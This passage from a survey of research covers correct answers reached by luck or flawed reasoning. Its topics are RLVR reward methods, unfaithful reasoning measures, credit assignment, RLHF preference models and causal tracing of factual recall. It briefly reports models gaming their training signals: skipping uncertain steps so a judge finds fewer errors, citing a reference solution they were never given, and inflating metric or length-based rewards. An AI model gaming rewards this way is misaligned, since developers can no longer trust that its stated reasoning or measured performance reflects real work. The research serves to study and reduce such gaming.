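Ding and colleagues next gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME. They conclude that flawed positives help early in training, when the model can rarely produce a sound solution and would otherwise get little positive feedback. Later, they think, flawed positives do harm by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is a comparison of training curves on an exam with only 30 questions.

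Their method, FAPO, tries to keep the early benefit. A sound correct rollout gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. A flawed positive gets 1 minus a penalty, and the default penalty is 1, so its reward is 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean, and a flawed positive has a negative advantage when

```
sound rollouts / wrong rollouts > 2/penalty − 1
```

With the default penalty, this happens once sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones. The table gives the advantages for three groups of eight.

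| Group of eight | Correct rollout, ordinary GRPO | Sound rollout, FAPO | Flawed positive, FAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.58 | +0.90 | −0.30 |
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +1.29 | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| 0 sound, 1 flawed, 7 wrong | +2.65 | none | +2.65 |

In the last group, the penalty has no effect, because the group contains only two different rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A lone lucky success on a hard question therefore keeps its full advantage of +2.65. This fits the idea of flawed positives as stepping stones, but the most heavily rewarded kind of luck goes unpenalized.

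A harsher penalty than the default worked better. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 without a penalty, 36.8 with the default, and 39.6 with the harsher penalty, which is 4/3 by the formula. That penalty starts to discourage flawed positives once there are half as many sound rollouts as wrong ones. The early benefit of rewarding flawed positives may therefore be short-lived.

#### The judge and its mistakes

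Qwen3-32B was too slow to judge every rollout in training, so Ding and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to replace it. Luck was a problem here again, because a judge that only classifies responses as flawed or not can be right by guessing, so they also trained it to locate the first error. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When the judge correctly classified a response as flawed, the reward was reduced by the distance between the predicted and true positions of the first error, divided by the number of steps.

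Before this training, the small judge caught 97.9% of flawed positives on a test set, but 31% of the responses it flagged were sound. Ding and colleagues found that such judges often object to minor or unnecessary points, such as a fraction left unsimplified. Training reduced false alarms to 12.5% of flagged responses, while the judge still caught 91.4% of flawed positives. The remaining false alarms matter most late in training, when a sound response that the judge flags can get a negative advantage.

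They compared FAPO with ordinary RLVR on a 32-billion-parameter model. GPQA-Diamond, the last benchmark in this table, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, ordinary | Flawed share, FAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
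| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

On AIME 2024, correct answers with sound reasoning rose from about 33% of responses to 39%, a larger gain than accuracy alone suggests. FAPO reduced flawed reasoning much less on the multiple-choice questions, where it was most common. Qwen3-32B identified the flawed responses and also supplied the training labels for the small judge, so some of the improvement could come from learning to avoid what that model labels as flawed. People who checked 20 correct responses per benchmark also found fewer flawed ones under FAPO (9 of 60) than under ordinary training (15 of 60), but the sample is small.

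A more detailed reward, the proportion of steps before the first error, did worse when Ding and colleagues tried it. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, which leaves fewer errors for a judge to find and less for a reader to check.

A response that contains an error and later corrects it still includes an invalid step, so under a strict reading of the definition it is a flawed positive. Ding and colleagues accept this classification for responses that depend on long self-correction, and report that FAPO led to shorter responses that relied less on self-correction. But noticing and fixing an error is a valid way to reach an answer, and a developer may well want to keep that ability.

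### Reweighting tokens within correct responses

Another approach takes less compute. It uses no judge and looks for tokens to which the model assigned low probability. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a geometry response that begins with a broken table, stray Korean text and irrelevant words, then reaches the right answer, 100. Its advantage was 2.65, the value for a lone success in a group of eight, and GRPO applied this to the gibberish too. They call this "positive-credit contamination". In rollouts from the first 50 updates of one training run, an AI annotator marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens per checkpoint as part of an error, with no sign that training was eliminating them.

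Their method, TACO, reduces the credit for surprising tokens in responses with a positive advantage. A low probability alone isn't suspicious, because every option may be improbable when the model is unsure. TACO therefore compares the token's surprise, log(1/P), where P is its probability, with the average surprise H that the model would expect at that point. With the default settings, the risk score r and the weight w on the token's advantage are

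```
r = log(1/P) − H − log(100)
w = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − e^(−r))   if r > 0, otherwise 1
```

A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprise of 9.2. If the model was fairly sure what came next (H = 0.5), r is 4.1 and the token keeps 11% of its credit. If the model was very unsure (H = 5), r is negative and the token keeps all of its credit.

Across four models, TACO raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO. The choice of tokens matters. On the smallest model, TACO averaged 31.7%, while reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate and strength gave 27.0%. Removing all credit from the risky tokens, rather than reducing it, gave 29.1%, probably because some rare tokens are useful. When Lou and colleagues doubled the length of training for two models, GRPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

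But rarity is a poor way to identify flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer by luck. A model with a firm misconception, or a habit of fitting formulas to the given numbers, writes its wrong steps with high probability, so TACO leaves their credit unchanged. The method seems better suited to removing noise than to removing shortcuts.

It also never reverses the direction of an update, since every token in a rewarded response keeps at least a tenth of its credit. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with the same limit. It shows a copy of the model a reference solution and uses the resulting change in each token's probability to set the size of that token's update, while the correctness of the final answer sets the direction. A wrong step in a lucky response may be reinforced less, but it is still reinforced. Yang, Qin and colleagues did not let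 the copy set the direction because, when it did, the model began to cite a "reference solution" it had not been given, and its accuracy fell after the first 10 to 20 updates.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

All of these repairs assume that the written steps are how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after k tokens and makes the model answer immediately. If P(k) is the probability that the model then gives to its eventual answer, and T is the full length of the reasoning, then

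```
CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(P(k), P(T)),   summed over k = 1, ..., T
```

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else. If the model gives its answer a probability of 95% throughout the reasoning, CIR is 0. If the probability is 5% for the first half and 95% for the second, CIR is about 0.25, using natural logarithms.

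The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to use. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

```
SR = 1 if answer(question, reasoning) = answer(reasoning alone), otherwise 0
```

This test is lenient because reasoning can leave out necessary steps and still point to one answer, so a low average is more informative than a high one.

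They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks, including geometry problems, small sudokus and matrix operations. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer. In one matrix task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate matrices. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

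If the reasoning contributes nothing on some tasks, a model should learn them equally well without it. Yu and colleagues therefore trained separate models to answer immediately. Compared with these, the models that reasoned were on average 5 points less accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This is good evidence that low scores reflect unused reasoning and aren't just caused by cutting the text short.

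They found two remedies. The first is to train the model to imitate a few reasoning traces from a stronger model before RLVR begins. On eight tasks with scores near zero, training on 64 traces per task raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Using more traces also raised accuracy from around 30% to between 50% and 63%, even though the traces had no separate final answers.

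The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question. The gains remained. A model could also raise CIR by answering worse when cut off early, so on a task it can do without reasoning, it would earn more reward by losing that ability.

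Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. In the prism response, the probability of 32 may well have jumped when the model multiplied by 1/8, which would count towards a high CIR. A low CIR doesn't show that the answer was lucky either, since the model may have computed it soundly without writing down the steps. But when CIR is low, a judge who finds every written step valid has learned little about how the model got the answer. The model may have recalled 32 before it wrote a flawless derivation, and FAPO would give that response full credit.

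## Luck in the environment and in human preference labels

An agent can also succeed because of chance in its environment. Someone who spends their rent money on lottery tickets and wins has still made a bad decision, however clearly they reasoned about it.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 0.6. The safe action is better, but the highest rewards all come from gambling.

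### Policies that imitate high-return episodes

Some methods learn by imitating recorded episodes. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action from what has happened so far and the return (total reward) that followed. The developer then specifies a high return, and the model takes the actions that usually came before high returns.

In the example, every recorded episode with a return of 2 contains the gamble. A policy asked for a return of 2 therefore always gambles, and earns 0.6 on average. It also gambles when asked for 0, because only losing gambles return 0. Its average return matches the requested return only when it is asked for 1.

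A policy trained to reach a requested return can do badly even when the request is modest. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task with a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the recorded agent chose at random, a third of the episodes that returned 1 contain the gamble. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the policy has already learned the proportion correctly. The error comes from selecting episodes by their return, which leaves out the gambles that lost.

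Paster and colleagues prove when this kind of imitation works. Given unlimited data and a perfect fit, a policy reliably reaches a goal z that occurs in the data if and only if

```
P(s_t | s_0, a_0, ..., a_(t−1)) = P(s_t | s_0, a_0, ..., a_(t−1), z reached)
```

Here s is a state of the environment and a is an action. Under this condition, knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no further information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 2 fails the condition because the gamble wins 30% of the time overall but always wins in episodes that returned 2. A return of 1 meets the condition because the safe action has only one possible result.

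Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's actual return with an average:

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the environment's next state.
2. A third network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to imitate actions given this average instead of the return that the episode happened to get.

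In the example, winning and losing gambles would together form one cluster with an average return of 0.6, and the safe choices would form another with an average of 1. The highest return that can be requested is then 1, and requesting it produces the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three games of chance, each with a maximum expected return of 1. On their gambling task, Decision Transformer scored −0.02 and ESPER scored 1.0. On a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99, but the paper gives both 0.2 and 0.8 for Decision Transformer, so the size of the gain is unclear.

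Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions instead of imitating successes, also scored 1.0 on the gambling task, but it did worse than ESPER in Connect Four (0.61) and 2048 (0.70). So averaging over wins and losses is enough for a simple gamble, and ESPER's advantage appears in longer games. But ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and its results vary with the training settings and with which clusters it finds.

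### Taking luck out of the advantage

Policy gradient methods learn from losing gambles as well as winning ones, so their updates are correct on average. They usually subtract a baseline, which is the return the agent could expect before it acted. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as this baseline. If the agent gambles half the time, its expected return is 0.8, so a winning gamble has an advantage of +1.2 and a losing one has −0.8. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average advantage of gambling is −0.2. Training will eventually discourage gambling, even though each win reinforces it.

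This baseline removes only what was predictable before the action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what remains. Alice joins a soccer game with strangers and plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even game, the baseline is 0 and all her actions, including her mistakes, get an advantage of +1.

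After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is. If teams with a partner like Megan win 90% of the time, the expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the advantage falls to +0.2. It is fair to include Megan's skill in the expected result because Alice's play didn't cause it.

Mesnard and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let G be the return, X the state when the agent acted, A the action, π the policy, and Φ some information that became available later. The hindsight advantage is

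```
G − V(X, Φ)
```

where V(X, Φ) is the average return given both X and Φ. Using it leaves the expected update unchanged if Φ is independent of the action, given the state:

```
P(A | X, Φ) = π(A | X)
```

Under this condition, the hindsight advantage also has no higher variance than the ordinary one.

Suppose a weighted coin decides the gamble, and the agent sees the coin afterwards whichever action it took. The coin is then valid hindsight information. If the coin lands on the winning side, the average return is 1.5, because the agent gambles half the time and gets 2, and otherwise gets 1. If it lands on the losing side, the average is 0.5.

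| Baseline and action | Advantage if the coin wins (30%) | Advantage if the coin loses (70%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, gamble | +1.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary, safe | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Hindsight, gamble | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Hindsight, safe | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The hindsight baseline leaves the averages unchanged but reduces the variance from 0.46 to 0.25, so the agent needs fewer episodes to learn that gambling is worse. A winning gamble still gets positive credit, because gambling yields more reward when the coin lands that way. The credit from a single episode therefore doesn't show whether gambling was a good decision.

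The independence condition is easy to break. If the agent saw the coin only when it gambled, seeing it would reveal the action. In the extreme case where Φ is the return itself, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes every outcome to chance.

In practice, a network learns to extract Φ from the whole episode. Φ must help predict the return, and the network is penalized if a classifier can use Φ to infer the agent's action. In a simple task where the reward was a score for the action plus random noise, more noise made ordinary policy gradient perform much worse but had little effect on this method. With almost no noise, however, this method did worse than ordinary policy gradient. Φ still revealed a little about the action, so the method attributed some of the reward the agent had earned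 to chance.

A harder test had three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and use the key to open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In one version, the apples in an episode were either all worth 1 or all worth 10, chosen at random, so they could bring in 10 or 100, far more than the door. An ordinary actor-critic method, which uses a learned baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The hindsight method learned the task much faster, and it matched the ordinary method when every apple was worth 1.

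#### Relevance is not the same as skill

An earlier approach works backwards from the outcome to the action. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, estimate h, the probability that the agent took an action given the state it later reached, and compare it with the policy's original probability π. A later reward R contributes

```
(h/π − 1) × R
```

to the action's advantage. If the later state says nothing about the action, h equals π and the reward drops out. In the three-room task, for example, finding valuable apples says nothing about whether the agent took the key, so an accurate h would remove the apples from the key's credit.

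But this doesn't remove luck in the result of the action itself, because a bad decision can still be highly relevant to a good result. In the gambling example, a win is possible only after a gamble, so h is 1, π is 0.5, and a win contributes (2 − 1) × 2 = +2 to gambling, more than the ordinary +1.2. A loss contributes nothing, and a safe payoff contributes −1 because h for gambling is then 0. Wins make up 15% of all episodes and safe choices 50%, so the average is again −0.2.

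Mesnard and colleagues also found that hindsight credit assignment performed poorly in the three-room task, even with constant apple values. They suggest that errors in the learned estimate of h caused this, because the method relies heavily on that estimate.

#### Shapley credit

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They replace some of the actions in an episode with fresh choices from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own current policy. Where the simulated episode has the same state and action as the real one, they reuse the real result, including its luck. Elsewhere, they draw a new result. For a set Z of replaced actions,

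```
f(Z) = actual return − return with the actions in Z replaced
credit for action t = average of f(Z with t added) − f(Z)
```

The average is over all orders in which one could replace the actions, where Z is the set of actions replaced before t. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint payoff among players. The credits add up to the difference between the actual return and the return with every action replaced, and an action that made no difference gets zero credit.

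In a two-step task, an agent acts at random, and its first action picks a branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip immediately gives the agent 1 or 0, and the last action has no effect. After a win on the skill branch, the method gives expected credits of 0.375 to the last action and 0.125 to the choice of branch. After a win on the luck branch, it gives the last action zero and the choice of branch +0.25. After a loss there, the choice of branch gets −0.25. The irrelevant last action therefore gets the correct credit immediately, but the credit for choosing the luck branch is correct only on average.

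Li and colleagues ran a 100-step version in which only the first and last actions could matter. Without added noise, several other methods matched or beat theirs. They attribute this to using only one simulated episode for each real one. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method beat all the others, while REINFORCE and PPO failed. Hindsight credit assignment failed even without noise because it couldn't distinguish the two branches, which ended in the same observation.

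Each simulated episode uses as many environment steps as a real one. In the skill-and-luck test, this doubled the steps per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In another test, the agent had to make a series of correct choices while resisting a small immediate reward. The Shapley method, combined with replaying important parts of past episodes, was the only one that worked on chains longer than 10 steps. But it used 16 simulated episodes for each real one, and it was not the best method when Li and colleagues counted all the simulated steps.

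These tasks are small and artificial, and the method requires rerunning an episode from the middle with different actions. That is easy for text, where VinePPO restarts a response from any step, but much harder for an agent whose actions affect other people.

### Human preferences about lucky episodes

The methods above assume that the reward is known. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of responses or episodes. To do this, they need a preference model, an assumption about how people choose. A person who sees a gamble that won may prefer it because it won or reject it because it was a bad bet.

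The usual model assumes that people judge the rewards they see. For two segments (stretches of an episode) σ₁ and σ₂, the partial-return model is

```
P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in σ₁ − sum of rewards in σ₂)
```

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge decisions. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s with the best possible play, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and playing perfectly afterwards. Then

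```
regret(σ) = sum over steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]
P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))
```

In the gambling example, V* is 1, so the safe action has a regret of 0 and the gamble has a regret of 0.4. The two models make different predictions about a person who compares a gamble with a safe choice:

| Comparison | Partial return prefers the gamble | Regret prefers the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
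| Winning gamble (2) against safe choice (1) | 73% | 40% |
| Losing gamble (0) against safe choice (1) | 27% | 40% |

The regret model ignores the result of the gamble because Q* already averages over wins and losses.

Both kinds of preference are reasonable, since someone can think that winning is better than losing and also that the bet was a mistake. Problems arise when an algorithm assumes the wrong kind. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action yields 0 and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. If people always prefer the better outcome, they rank a win above safety and safety above a loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, even though the risky action is a good bet only at 11. A learned reward function could therefore predict every preference correctly and still lead an agent to choose the wrong action.

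This proof assumes that people always choose the better outcome. If they choose it only most of the time, how often they choose it indicates how much better it is. Knox and colleagues prove that if preferences are based on regret, a reward function learned from unlimited data always has the same best policies as the true one, even without this variation.

#### What people actually prefer

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short routes for a delivery van on a grid. The regret model predicted their choices better than the partial return model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Giving each route a 50% probability would produce a loss of 0.69. The improvement is modest, since the two models typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57% and 54%.

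However, the van always went where its driver sent it, so luck played no part in the routes people judged. The regret model did better because it also accounts for where a route starts and ends. A van that has collected few coins but has nearly reached its destination looks good to most people, and partial return doesn't count how close it is.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, added luck with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. This let them compare regret with a third model, based on the change in expected return:

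```
rewards in the segment + V*(end state) − V*(start state)
```

The measure accounts for where the van ends up, but it also gives credit for a lucky exit. Without random events, it ranks segments exactly as regret does, so the earlier data couldn't distinguish the two. When ten people answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", the outcome-based model predicted 67.8% of their choices and regret predicted 65.9%, a difference too small to show whether people were judging decisions or results.

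Telling people what to judge didn't fix the problem in the tunnel experiment. When people were asked which path reflected better decision-making, the regret model predicted their preferences slightly less often, at 61.2%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A question intended to draw attention to outcomes unexpectedly shifted preferences towards the regret model on another measure.

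Training had a clearer effect in the version without luck, where the share of choices that matched the regret model rose from 68.8% to 75.4% after people learned to calculate regret. But this takes effort, and the benefit disappeared when people had to apply the lesson in an unfamiliar game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could collect both kinds of preference on purpose, since one shows which outcomes people want and the other which risks are worth taking.

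#### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people do judge decisions, most RLHF systems model their preferences incorrectly. In the gambling example, people who follow the regret model choose the gamble over the safe action 40% of the time, whether it wins or loses. An algorithm that assumes partial return will therefore assign winning and losing the same reward, 0.4 below the safe payoff. These rewards are wrong, but the difference of −0.4 equals the gamble's advantage under optimal play, Q* − V*, so an agent that maximises the learned reward will choose the safe action.

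*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds generally. In any state, the best action has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so treating exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This may be why partial return works well in practice even though it describes human preferences poorly.

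The mistake can do harm when the advantages are estimated. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any preference between segments of equal length, so the data leave that constant undetermined, but it matters a great deal when the agent can decide how long an episode lasts. An agent that gets a reward of −1 for each step towards a goal will try to reach it quickly, but if the learned function has shifted so that each step gets +1, the agent will avoid the goal forever.

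Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. They compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The agents' performance differed in 75 runs, and their explanation correctly predicted the direction in 73 of them. If a loop earned a positive total, the first agent kept repeating it, which helped only in tasks where never finishing was the right policy. Including zero-reward steps after the end of an episode brought the learned values closer to true advantages but didn't fully solve the problem.

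This difficulty mostly does not arise in current practice with language models, because developers usually treat a whole response as one action and maximise its score without considering later turns. It then makes no difference whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The distinction would matter if developers used the learned scores to plan over a long conversation.

### Reward models that are right for the wrong reason

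A reward model can also predict preferences correctly from a feature that merely correlates with quality, which is called causal confusion. Its correct predictions are then lucky in the same way as the name rule's correct answer about Lindgren's birthplace.

Suppose that in 95% of comparisons between chatbot answers, the answer people prefer is the longer one. A model that estimates quality directly might predict 90% of the preferences. One that only measures length would predict 95%, so training favours length. Testing on held-out comparisons from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because length correlates with quality there too.

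The association breaks when a developer trains a policy against the reward model. If quality and length are both measured in points and always rise together in the data, a reward model that gives each a weight of 0.5 makes the same predictions on that data as one that rewards only quality. But the policy can write an answer that loses 1 point of quality and gains 10 points of length, which raises the learned reward by 4.5.

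In the delivery-van experiments, people's preferences sometimes fit the assumed model well but still led to a bad reward function, because of the undetermined constant rather than a misleading feature. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge routes by partial return, which raised the share of choices that matched the partial-return model from 53.7% to 75.5%. But the reward functions learned from these choices often led to poor driving, because the data had too few pairs in which one van finished early and the other kept going. Such pairs are needed to learn whether finishing is good. When the researchers added 50 of them with artificial labels, the learned reward functions produced near-optimal driving more often.

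More data of the usual kind would not help much in the chatbot example either, because the longer answer would still nearly always be the better one. The reward model needs comparisons in which the longer answer is not better, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one, or a good answer against a padded rewording of itself.

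## How lucky answers distort attribution and circuits

Attribution assigns credit for an output to parts of the model. For example, when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", researchers use attribution to find which internal parts produced the answer. They usually start from prompts that the model completes correctly. If some of those answers are lucky, attribution also credits the parts that produced them.

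The models in these studies are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Attention heads update it with information from earlier tokens, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) update it by transforming the information already at that token.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model in three ways on each prompt:

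1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject, here "The Space Needle", so that the model loses much of the information about what the prompt describes.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but set one hidden state back to its clean value.

If P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer in each run, then

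```
total effect    = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)
```

A state with a large indirect effect carried much of the information that the noise destroyed. Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. The MLPs seemed responsible, because restoring ten layers of MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall stored facts when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

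Lucky answers can enter a study when researchers select the facts. Meng and colleagues called a fact "known" if GPT-2 XL's continuation named the right answer before any other capitalised word. A lucky guess could also pass this test. In one of their traces, the model seems to guess from the word "performing" that a person plays the piano, and no MLPs at the person's name are decisive.

Averaging then hides the differences between facts. An average of 8.7 points could mean that restoring the state recovers 8.7 points for every fact, or about 22 points for 40% of the facts and nothing for the rest. Confident answers also count for more, because the effect is a difference in probability. Suppose noise lowers the probability of one recalled fact from 60% to 5%, and restoring a mid-layer state raises it to 35%. Noise also lowers two guesses from 6% to 3% each, and restoring the same state doesn't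 change them. The average indirect effect is 10 points, all of it from the recalled fact. If restoring a late-layer state recovers 2 of the 3 lost points for each guess and nothing for the fact, its average effect is only 1.3 points, although it helps with two of the three answers.

### Recall, heuristics and guesses under the same test

Saynova and colleagues, who provided the Lindgren example, developed a method called PRISM to study these cases separately. It applies three criteria to a prompt and the model's prediction:

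- The prediction must complete a fact, with an answer of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace.
- The prediction must be confident, which they define as appearing among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt.
- The prediction must not depend on a heuristic, such as guessing nationality from a name.

A prediction that doesn't complete a fact is generic language modelling. One that completes a fact without confidence is guesswork, a confident one that depends on a heuristic is heuristics recall, and one that meets all three criteria is exact fact recall. Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects for the heuristics recall cases, because the model can't have memorised anything about them. For exact fact recall, they required a correct answer, no detected heuristic, and a subject whose Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views in 2019, since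 models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects.

They traced 1,000 examples of each kind in GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | Example prompt and prediction | Where tracing finds the main effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic language modelling | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
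| Heuristics recall | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine | No decisive position |
| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | Middle-layer MLPs, last token of the subject |

Saynova and colleagues found that only exact recall clearly showed the pattern Meng and colleagues had reported, in which mid-layer MLPs are decisive. But when they traced a mixture of 330 recalled, 340 heuristic and 330 guessed predictions, the average showed that pattern too. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that mid-layer MLPs were decisive, although two thirds of the sample doesn't support this.

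The researchers divided each indirect effect by the total effect so that confident predictions wouldn't dominate the averages. In the invented example above, this changes the averages to 18% for the mid-layer state and 44% for the late one, which reverses their order. In the real mixture, it weakened the mid-layer peak but didn't remove it. Saynova and colleagues suggest comparing the averages with and without this adjustment, because a difference may mean that a dataset mixes several kinds of prediction.

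#### How many "known" facts are known

The mixture was artificial, so it doesn't show that the original data had the same problem. Saynova and colleagues therefore checked the 1,209 facts that they identify as the basis of the original conclusion. These facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built, and GPT-2 XL completes all of them correctly.

A heuristic could have produced the answer for 510 of these facts. The wording of the prompt suggested the answer in 335 cases, as when "a product created by" leads to "Apple". The name suggested it in 155 cases, as with "Italy" for Giuseppe Angeli, and both did in 20 cases. The subjects of 365 facts had so few page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised those facts. Of these, 172 were also among the 510. Only 478 facts, or 40%, had a popular subject and no detected heuristic.

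The true share of lucky answers could be lower or higher than 60%. It could be lower because the filters show only that a heuristic was available, and GPT-2 XL may have known that Angeli was Italian as well as associating the name with Italy. It could be higher because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so the researchers couldn't test for guesses, and some of the 478 may be guesses.

Some of the data had more basic faults. Adding noise to the subject made the right answer more likely for 22 facts, so those answers probably didn't depend on knowing the subject. Many of these prompts asked about religion, and the answer was always "Islam". Another eight prompts contained the word "not", and the dataset counted false completions of them as correct. For example, it accepted "medicine" as the ending of "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of". Those eight are verifier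 false positives rather than lucky answers.

#### What survives of the fact-recall finding

These results support the claim that mid-layer MLPs help to recall facts. The pattern is clearest in the examples that are most likely to be recall, and it is absent in generic language modelling, which shouldn't need stored facts. But Saynova and colleagues correct the assumption that this mechanism explains correct answers in general.

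Saynova and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier study by Mor Geva and colleagues, which also used CounterFact. Geva's team blocked the attention that carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt, and this reduced the probability of the answer by about 60%. Saynova and colleagues measured drops of 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, so the 60% figure may well be an average of the two.

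PRISM's evidence about lucky answers is indirect. The invented people have no real nationality, so the heuristic predictions can't be correct, and the method doesn't require guesses to be correct. Applying the results to lucky correct outputs requires assuming that the model processes a guess the same way whether or not it is right. This seems reasonable, since a model that is guessing has no access to the correct answer.

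The study has other limits. The models were GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, all now old, and the prompts covered only seven types of fact. The 1,322 exact-recall examples for GPT-2 XL came from 191 facts. The filters also missed some heuristics. In 1,771 cases, GPT-2 XL made a confident prediction about an invented subject that no filter could explain, such as predicting that "Nina Schopenhauer" worked in philosophy. Results also differed between high-probability and low-probability predictions of the same kind, which suggests that the four scenarios are themselves mixtures.

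Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 correctly completed CounterFact facts per model. GPT and Llama models showed the early MLP pattern, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention had the larger effect. The researchers attribute the difference to architecture, and they may be right. But because they selected facts by correctness, the Qwen models may instead have answered more of the questions by heuristics, and the averages can't distinguish these explanations.

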